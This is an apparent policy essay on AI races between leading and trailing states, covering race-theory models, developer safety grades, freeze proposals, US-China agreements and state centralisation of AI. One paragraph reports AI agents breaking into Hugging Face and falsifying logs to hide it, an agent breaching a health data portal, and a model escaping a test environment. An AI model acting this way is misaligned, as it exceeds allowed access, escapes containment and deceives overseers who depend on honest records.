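The catch-up equation from growth theory suggests how a lead might become permanent. In the earlier example, a country with open selection eventually reached the frontier, which grew by 2% a period. If AI raised the frontier's growth to 5% and did nothing for the follower, the follower would settle at 0.06/(1.05 − 0.96), or two-thirds of the frontier. The lead would then be permanent, although both would grow at the same rate. If the follower's own research also improved, so that γ rose from 0.96 to 0.98, it would settle at about 86%. The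 dispute is therefore largely about whether followers will get the same research tools, and enough chips to use them.

The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If AI progress became three times as fast, a model seven months behind would be as far behind in ability as one 21 months behind is today.

Even a temporary lead can be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind at hacking, so the organisations had until roughly October or November.

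## Whether being behind makes a state take more risk

Anthropic gave up part of its lead for the sake of caution when it held Mythos back from general sale, but a developer that is behind has no lead to give up. Mathematical models of technology races suggest that followers tend to take more risk than leaders, but that much of the danger comes from how leaders respond to them.

### Safety at the cost of speed

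In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

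A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. At full enmity, each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ and still beat a follower that takes no precautions. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.3, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to the leader's victory.

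Less enmity lets the leader choose a higher safety level. With the same lead and e = 0.5, it can choose 0.4. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. To win itself, it would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, which would make its expected payoff less than 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the follower's is (1 − e) times the leader's.

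In this model, the follower takes more risk than the leader whenever there is any enmity between them. But the follower never wins, and its risk-taking does harm only by forcing the leader to cut precautions. If the follower reduces the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level also halves.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. In AI, the closest rival to the leading American developer has usually been another American developer, not a Chinese one. China could still matter more if enmity towards it is much greater. In an invented example, a domestic rival 0.05 behind with enmity of 0.2 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.25, while a foreign rival 0.2 behind with enmity of 0.9 would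 allow only 0.22.

### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. When the range of capabilities is wider, who wins depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows |
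|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so only comparisons between them are informative. Teams are always safest when they do not know where they stand, because they then have little reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. At full enmity, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team at 0.5 chooses 0.25 and a team at 1.5 chooses 0.75. The weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely.

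If all teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams may discover that they are close and both cut corners, so full information can be worse than partial information. But it can also reveal a gap so large that the follower has no reason to compete hard and the leader can take its time.

### When the follower might win

A small lead does not guarantee victory in a real race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model through a number called decisiveness. If the leader is 0.2 ahead after accounting for what both sides give up for safety, the follower wins 40% of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 23% at 6 and 2% at 20. Because the follower can win, its own carelessness can cause the disaster.

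In one model of AI races, decisive races are usually more dangerous because a little extra speed is worth a lot in them. Knowing the rival's capability makes a race safer than knowing only one's own, except when the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, this reverses at a decisiveness of about 6.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one, as most new AI models are, and low when progress depends on finding an unexpected idea, as it did with reasoning models in 2024.

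A useful historical case is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly thought it was behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A state can therefore behave like a reckless follower even when it is ahead, which is a good reason to measure the gap in AI carefully.

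These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The American missile programme is evidence that fear of being behind makes states hurry, but states can hurry without skipping precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of a small gap with a capable leader, which is a strange description because South Africa was so far behind the superpowers.

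An extension of the basic model that also counts the loser's precautions suits AI better, because developers run many risky experiments on the way to a finished system. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's precautions counted. This is because each side's caution slows only that side but makes both safer.

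### Followers that can wait

In both of these models, a state chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that can wait for better knowledge. They start with different levels of technical knowledge, and each has some chance of learning more in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the highest of three knowledge levels, the technology is perfectly safe.

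A follower that is far behind holds back because cutting corners would give it little chance of winning. One that is only mildly hostile holds back because winning would not be worth the danger. A capable and very hostile follower deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, since it can then get the same performance from a version it understands. In this case a close race is safer than an unequal one, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

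Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one of their examples, with low enmity, the follower stays out of the race if full deployment has more than about a 17% chance of disaster. An improvement that lowers the chance to just below 17% brings the follower back in, which raises the overall risk. Once the technology is fairly safe, further safety research reduces the overall risk.

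These results depend on strong assumptions. Each state knows the other's position, a single success ends the race, and a disaster is worse for everyone than losing. Effort costs nothing, and being ahead does not by itself speed up a state's research. The third level is safe by definition, although the results are similar without that assumption.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals will keep racing to build artificial general intelligence however large the shared catastrophe would be. For example, if a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying both countries, and a state's own system carries the same chance, deploying first leaves the danger unchanged and wins the prize. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the state's choice. It does matter if the rival might wait, or if waiting would make the technology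 safer.

### How developers have behaved

China resembles the capable follower in these models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the models are right, Chinese developers can be expected to take fewer precautions than American ones.

There is some evidence that trailing states take more risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models. Zhipu signed, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI limits, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got grades in the C range, and no Chinese company got better than a D.

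Yet Meta and xAI, both American, also got no better than a D. They were behind their American rivals at the time, so the grades fit the idea that trailing companies take less care, whatever their country. The grades could also reflect other differences, such as in managers' beliefs or in how much a company publishes in English. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety policies, so any later comparison partly reflects the effect of that law.

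Publishing model parameters is a clearer risk, because a developer cannot recall the model afterwards and users can strip out its safeguards. Chinese developers publish their best models more often than American ones do, probably because publishing attracts users to companies whose models are not the strongest. But openness does not prove recklessness, since the Swiss universities behind Apertus published everything to support public research.

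Developers further behind do not look especially careless. South Korea's Naver, Canada's Cohere and the UAE's G42 have all published safety policies. As Stafford and colleagues would expect, none of them is close enough to the frontier to gain much by neglecting safety. Their models are also less dangerous.

The leader's safety record in 2026 is not reassuring. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also escaped from a British test environment. Counting incidents would not show who is safer, because outsiders learn most about the companies that test and report most.

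The evidence on governments is equally mixed. The American centre that tests AI models has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States leads in AI and Britain is far behind, so being behind cannot be the main reason a government neglects safety testing. The best evidence that trailing leads to more risk-taking concerns developers that are close to one another, and it is thin.

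### Who gains from a freeze

A limit on AI could close a trailing state's gap with the leader or preserve it, depending on how the limit works. Suppose the state is seven months behind. If the limit covers only the most powerful training runs, the leader stops, the follower carries on, and the gap closes in about seven months. If everyone stops where they are, the follower stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If both sides slow to half speed, the follower needs fourteen months to reach the leader's present level.

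The leader could pull away again when a freeze ended, because data centres would keep adding chips during it and most of the new supply goes to the United States. A follower could use the time to build its own chip industry, but DeepSeek's founder expects China's shortage of manufacturing capacity to last about five years, much longer than any pause that has serious support.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. Amodei also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead. This combination was close to the worst one for Beijing, because China would slow down and lose inputs at the same time.

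Chinese state media predictably dismissed the plan. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that the state-owned China Daily compared it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argued that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one both aim to contain China. They have a point about Amodei's proposal, but Global Times, the Party newspaper that published the article, was unlikely to find experts who disagreed.

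Chinese objections go beyond the terms of that proposal. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a government adviser who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wants regulation to focus on making systems trustworthy. Gao's laboratory runs the trial platform for China's national computing network, so he also has professional reasons to favour growth.

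Chinese officials do acknowledge the danger. On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, the country's standards administration released an updated safety framework. It describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, and calls for vigilance about whether progress might outrun human control. Amodei had given the same reason for slowing down.

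The state in the lead can also refuse limits on AI. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Rivalry gives both countries a reason to refuse, and a follower that rejected every limit would look much like a leader that did the same.

### What a follower might accept

A follower could accept a limit if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcement as long as each side gains more by keeping it than by racing. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is nearly level has too good a chance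 of winning to give up the race.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. Washington has offered China no such bargain on AI. Trump does not want to share the American lead, and Washington's November rule on foreign data centres reduced China's access to chips. Without an incentive such as more chips or shared research, Beijing has little reason to accept a cap on its models.

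The United States and China have agreed only on measures that place little burden on the trailing state. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they promised a channel for AI incidents at a summit in Washington in late September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a regular dialogue, due to meet by November.

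Analysts who spoke to VOA differed on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

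A warning also gives the rival information about what a developer's models can do. In the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this information could make the race safer if it shows that the two sides are far apart, or more dangerous if it shows that they are close and the race is decisive. A channel restricted to accidents would probably reveal too little for either effect to be large, and it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

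Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

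*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the promise to keep humans in charge would work. The word "major" is also open to interpretation. But such a promise sets a trailing state back much less than a cap on training would, because neither army has to give up a weapon or a model. Bessent said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, which is probably why both leaders could make it.

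### Britain's Manchester Compact

A distant follower has almost no chance of winning the race but would suffer from a disaster like everyone else. Limits on frontier developers mostly restrict companies in other countries, and a state that helps write the rules and check compliance gains influence it could not get from its own models.

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the prime minister's pitch that Britain can be an honest broker. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should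 be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four is a pause or a cap on computing power, so the compact does not raise the question of who would gain from a freeze. China could sign it without giving up the chance to catch up. Beijing would probably find independent checking the hardest part to accept, since external safety assessments are optional in China and the government would be wary of foreign experts examining Chinese companies' models. It might prefer to work through its own partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

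The checks would suit Britain, which is already offering its AI Security Institute's expertise to companies and other governments. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The proposal can still be sincere, since Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

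Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign the compact in November 2027. Most of the developers it would cover are American, and in September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

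## Whether trailing states centralise more than the leader

On the evidence of 2026, trailing states do not generally centralise AI more than the leader does. China and the United Arab Emirates are more centralised than the United States, but Japan, India and the United Kingdom are not. The US government has also moved towards central control while American companies were well ahead. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that governments tend to take charge of an input when their country is behind in it and cannot count on buying it.

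### Seven governments compared

The table rates seven governments on the five questions about centralisation. A high rating means one public authority has most of the control. The ratings are rough judgements, and another reader could reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Country | Who owns the compute | Who decides who uses it | How many developers the state backs | Who can overrule whom on policy | Who can stop a release |
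|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low. Companies own nearly all of it | Medium. Owners choose their customers, but Washington licenses chip exports | Low. No champion; the Genesis Mission funds 297 research projects | Medium. The president can issue orders, but Congress controls money and states pass AI laws | Medium. No approval before launch, but an export order took two models offline for 18 days |
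| China | Medium. Private firms lead in AI cloud services, and state telecoms are expanding | Medium. Beijing approves Nvidia imports; a trial scheduler reached 7% of compute | Low. Dozens compete, many with local state investors | High. Party commissions outrank ministries, though provinces spend their own money | High. Services need a security assessment before public launch |
| South Korea | Low. Mostly companies; the state plans to fund 10,000 chips | Medium. The science ministry lends chips to chosen teams | High. Officials cut three of six teams and plan one pooled venture | Medium. The president chairs a committee, but ministries spend the money | Low. Officials can order corrections, but only for models above a very high threshold |
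| Japan | Low. Mostly companies, plus state research machines | Low. The trade ministry pays part of the bill for selected developers | Medium. Many, with a large sum reportedly planned for one | Low. The cabinet decides unanimously | Low. The government can only advise |
| United Kingdom | Low. The state owns a few research machines | Medium. Panels and officials allocate the public machines | Low. A state fund backs a range of start-ups | Medium. A Cabinet committee binds ministers, but the Treasury holds the money | Low. The AI Security Institute tests by agreement |
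| India | Low. Private cloud companies own the national mission's 38,000 chips | Medium. A ministry's portal and committee approve users | Medium. Twelve developers, with Sarvam favoured early | Low. One ministry runs the mission but cannot direct the others | Low. The ministry dropped a permission rule within weeks in 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | High. State-backed G42 probably owns the main site's chips | Medium. OpenAI will use the first site, and Washington sets conditions | High. A state lab and G42 | High. One man chairs the AI council, G42 and the investment company MGX | Medium. Officials control domestic developers as owners |

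Distance from the frontier explains little of this. Japan and the UAE are both much further behind than China, yet Japan's ratings are nearly all low and the UAE's are mostly high. The United States, which leads, has more medium ratings than Japan, India or Britain.

Among the American ratings, the one for stopping a release is the most debatable, because it rests on the June 2026 directive. The Commerce Department may have stretched export law to issue that directive, and a court ruling against the government would lower the rating. China's high rating is also somewhat generous, because the assessment mostly checks content and a company can often launch a new version without filing again.

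### How much compute governments own

Governments' share of AI compute has fallen. In the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset of large AI systems, governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The rest had mixed ownership, a category that includes private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

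The leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference is enough to increase the size of company systems relative to public ones eightfold.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the true public share is probably below 15%. The study does not split this share by country. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the dataset is no longer maintained, and the public version removes the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures, so it can't be used to work out reliably how much compute the Chinese state owns.

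Individual machines give a rough idea for other places. The US Department of Energy's Frontier was the world's most powerful AI supercomputer in 2023. It has the computing power of about 14,600 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 2% of the US computing power in the dataset in March 2025. The department's most expensive machines cost $600 million each, while xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion.

Public machines matter more in Europe. The dataset recorded the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in the EU in March 2025. JUPITER, the public supercomputer that Germany switched on later that year, has about 24,000 chips of similar power. If added to the dataset, it would make up about a third of the EU total. This overstates the public share because the dataset misses many private clusters.

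The state's role in planned data centres varies more with the country than with its distance from the frontier. In its 2025 list of planned clusters, Epoch AI classed the Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi company Humain's project as public-private. It classed a three-gigawatt project in South Korea and a one-gigawatt project in India by the conglomerate Reliance Industries as private. It estimated that the Reliance site would hold 450,000 chips, almost twelve times as many as the Indian government's portal offers. Plans this large often shrink, but India's biggest buyer of chips will probably be a private company.

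In China, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all hold significant shares of the AI cloud market, as Jernite and colleagues note, and none of them is state-owned. The state telecom companies are expanding their computing. Yicai Global's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that China Mobile is cutting its capital spending to 136.6 billion yuan ($19.7 billion) in 2026 but putting much more of it into computing. Even if the whole 136.6 billion yuan went on AI, it would be less than a tenth of what Amazon plans to spend.

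Beijing has centralised the counting of computing power more than the ownership of it. China's industry ministry publishes a national total for AI computing power. The United States publishes no such figure because private companies own most of the infrastructure, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

### State money and the number of developers

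Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures on the website *US vs China*. China's government guidance funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. That average equals about 60 cents for each dollar of private AI investment in China in 2025.

The American ratio is far lower. Federal agencies have committed just over $5 billion, or less than 2 cents per private dollar, to the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up science. Major agencies also committed about $7 billion to cloud contracts in fiscal 2022, according to a figure cited by Jernite and colleagues, and including those contracts brings the total to about 4 cents.

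Both ratios are crude because the Chinese funds counted some factory automation as AI, and Stanford's figure leaves out what companies spend from their own revenue. Budgets also understate Beijing's role. DiPippo and colleagues find that since about 2022, as local budgets tightened, the Party and government have moved from direct spending towards mandates, which pass the cost to companies. For example, a rule that a data centre must use Chinese chips costs the treasury very little.

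China has at least as many developers near the frontier as the United States, which suggests that trailing has not made its government concentrate them. Testers have put models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek within nine months of the best American ones. Jernite and colleagues count more Chinese than American publishers of very large open-weight models, and eight in the rest of the world. Size is a poor guide to quality, however, and those eight are not close to the leaders. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

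### The Genesis Mission

The US government is extending its own role in AI while US companies lead. An executive order created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order likened it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the comparison is exaggerated. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 agencies are taking part and that industry partners have committed $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to models.

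The programme had selected 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The teams come from national laboratories, universities and companies. They usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*). It is a research grant programme with unusually good computers, and the federal agencies' funding is less than 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

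The mission also lacks a secure budget. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate bill would limit Genesis work to about $468 million. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact. He disputed claims that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Japan's AI headquarters has a similar problem, because it can coordinate ministries but cannot fund them.

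### The accord and other federal powers

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year, each is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

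Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. The American signatories have promised outside audits and need no government approval to launch a model. They hire their own auditors, and nothing in the published deadlines lets an auditor delay a model. Chinese developers need the state's approval before a public launch but can skip outside safety assessments.

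The companies still have reasons to keep their promises, because the government is a large customer and can restrict their exports, as it did in June. Jernite and colleagues cite contract disputes and national-security designations affecting Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 as evidence that pressure on one or two companies can spread through the whole industry.

Concentrated private ownership of compute makes central control easier because the government has fewer companies to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners of compute held 63% of the world total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. One letter to Anthropic took two of the world's strongest models offline. Beijing would have to write to many more companies to have a similar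 effect on its own industry.

The United States also has power over data centres in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and the nationality of their operators. It argues that Washington could use American operators to regulate chips already installed abroad, which is hard to do with ordinary export controls. No trailing state has comparable power over American data centres.

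### Proposals for a single American project

Some Americans want the government to go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

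Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a centralised US AI project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought that China would notice the project and might sabotage it or start its own. Their argument applies especially to a leader, because rivals have less reason to sabotage a project that is far behind.

The US government had not combined AI development into a single project by December 2026. Genesis supports hundreds of teams, and the accord leaves the companies as competitors. But the case for a single project does not depend on the country being behind, since its supporters want to protect a lead and cite China's progress as the reason for urgency.

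### What AI 2027 predicted for China

The best-known forecast that a trailing state would centralise comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, China is about six months behind the United States and has about 12% of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026 its leader decides to nationalise AI research. Over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and share their methods, data and chips. The government builds a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

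The starting conditions were close to reality. China's developers were six to nine months behind in late 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that about 10% to 15% of AI compute is in China, depending on the data it uses. The government was also worried about the gap and lacked enough advanced chips.

The merger forecast in the scenario has not happened. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax still release competing models, and Meituan and Xiaomi have joined them. The scenario allowed a year for the researchers to come together, so that part of the forecast runs until mid-2027. Compute should already be visibly pooled, but the evidence points to dispersal. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) counted more than 30 Chinese cities developing AI compute centres. The national trial platform reaches only a small part of China's AI compute, and it schedules machines for many customers rather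 than giving them all to one developer.

A secret project is possible, but one that used half the country's chips would be hard to hide, because large companies would lose much of their supply.

Beijing's draft 2 trillion yuan plan comes close to the forecast. It would put state companies in charge of much of the infrastructure, which RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* describes as a nationwide network of data centres and hubs, but the reported terms would not merge the developers that use it. South Korea's pooled venture comes closer, although South Korea is a democracy and the companies asked for the venture.

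The forecast may have failed because it assumed that China's leaders would see AI as a race to AGI. American Affairs argues that the central government has not settled on a single approach, and that the most influential view in China treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. A government that holds this view would rather have AI in many factories than in one secure zone. If Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI was near, they would find a merger more attractive.

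The AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in early 2026, which was too early to judge the Chinese merger, so their review does not settle the question. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. In April, Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, brought forward their forecasts for advanced AI by about a year and a half, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch sees an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and events, but these are mostly about the technology. A forecast can be accurate about the pace of AI and still be wrong about how a government will respond.

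### Political system, size and tradition

The two most centralised governments in the table, China and the UAE, are the only autocracies. Of the four trailing democracies, only South Korea is clearly more centralised than the United States, and only in how it chooses developers. Centralisation in the table therefore matches political system more closely than distance from the frontier. But no autocracy leads in AI, so evidence from AI alone cannot show whether one would loosen its control once it was ahead.

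DiPippo and colleagues describe how Beijing reserves upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive sectors for state-owned companies. It leaves AI, electric vehicles, biotechnology and drones to private firms, which it steers through regulation, small state shareholdings and Party influence within them. China leads the world in electric vehicles and drones and trails in AI models, yet the government's approach to all three is broadly the same.

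The trend under Xi also counts against the idea that trailing causes centralisation. DiPippo and colleagues find that China's industrial policy became more centralised as its aims moved from growth and catching up towards security, self-reliance and leadership at the frontier. If being behind were the main cause, control should have eased as China closed the gap in many industries. But American restrictions also grew during those years and could explain part of the trend.

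Country size probably affects how many developers a state can support. The UAE relies on two main organisations, while India backs twelve developers and China has thousands of AI firms. Size explains less of the rest of the table, since Britain and South Korea have fairly similar populations but choose developers very differently.

A country's history of state involvement in industry is also a weak guide to how far it centralises AI. France created a national computer champion in the 1960s but leaves Mistral mostly to private investors. India, which has a long history of state-owned industry, rents its chips from private companies.

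### Chips, models and applications

Comparing parts of the AI industry within one country holds its political system and size constant. In China, the state is most active in chips, where the country trails most. Beijing limits imports, funds chosen manufacturers and wants data centres to use domestic hardware. The 2026 Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on key technologies, including integrated circuits. The state leaves model development much more to competition among developers, who are only months behind.

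The United States has a similar pattern. It leads in models and AI chip design, but depends on Taiwan to manufacture the best chips. In 2025 the government took a 10% stake in Intel, an American chipmaker with its own factories, as a condition of paying the rest of a subsidy. Jernite and colleagues call this closer to the Chinese model of state-owned enterprises, and note that Washington more commonly funds technology companies by buying their services. Some Intel shareholders have challenged the stake in court.

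So both governments intervene most where they are behind. But chip factories are also very expensive and matter to national security, and either could be the real reason for intervening. China generates far more electricity than the United States, yet state companies run its grid, so cost and security seem to matter even where a state isn't behind.

China has national targets for spreading AI through the economy, and American Affairs finds no comparable American mandate across sectors. But China isn't clearly behind in using AI, so trailing is a poor explanation for the targets.

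### Foreign denial

Washington has restricted chip sales to China and the UAE more than to any other trailing state in the table. These restrictions probably strengthened a tendency to centralise that already existed in both countries. China's state chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before the main American controls. Abu Dhabi's ruling family founded G42 in 2018, five years before Washington limited the emirate's access to chips.

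The June 2026 directive was a better test because it affected both allies and rivals. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) had observed in February that many countries were building their own AI to hedge against a change of rules in Washington. After the shutdown, most governments reacted with speeches and plans. South Korea went furthest by pooling its developers' resources, but its officials had already started to doubt their contest after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. A sudden loss of access doesn't seem to be enough to make a government centralise if it has neither the money nor the companies to do so.

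### Before and after falling behind

The most useful cases are those in which one country's position changed, because its political system and traditions stayed much the same. In 2021 China had the largest language model in the world, Wu Dao 2.0, and its regulators were cracking down on technology companies. After ChatGPT made the American lead obvious, the leadership responded by giving the planning commission a coordinating role, which was a step towards centralisation. But it also loosened control in some ways, by softening its draft rules for generative AI and relying on private companies to catch up.

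Japan's chip industry better fits the claim that states centralise more when they trail. The trade ministry organised joint research when Japanese companies trailed IBM in the 1970s, let the collaboration lapse when those companies led in the 1980s, and started a series of new projects after the industry slumped in the 1990s.

The United States did much the same after Japan overtook it in the world chip market. In 1987, the federal government began paying about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American chipmakers. In both countries the state shared the cost of research and left the companies to compete over products, so these cases are evidence of only mild centralisation. American companies regained the largest share of the world market in 1993, and federal funding for Sematech ended in 1996.
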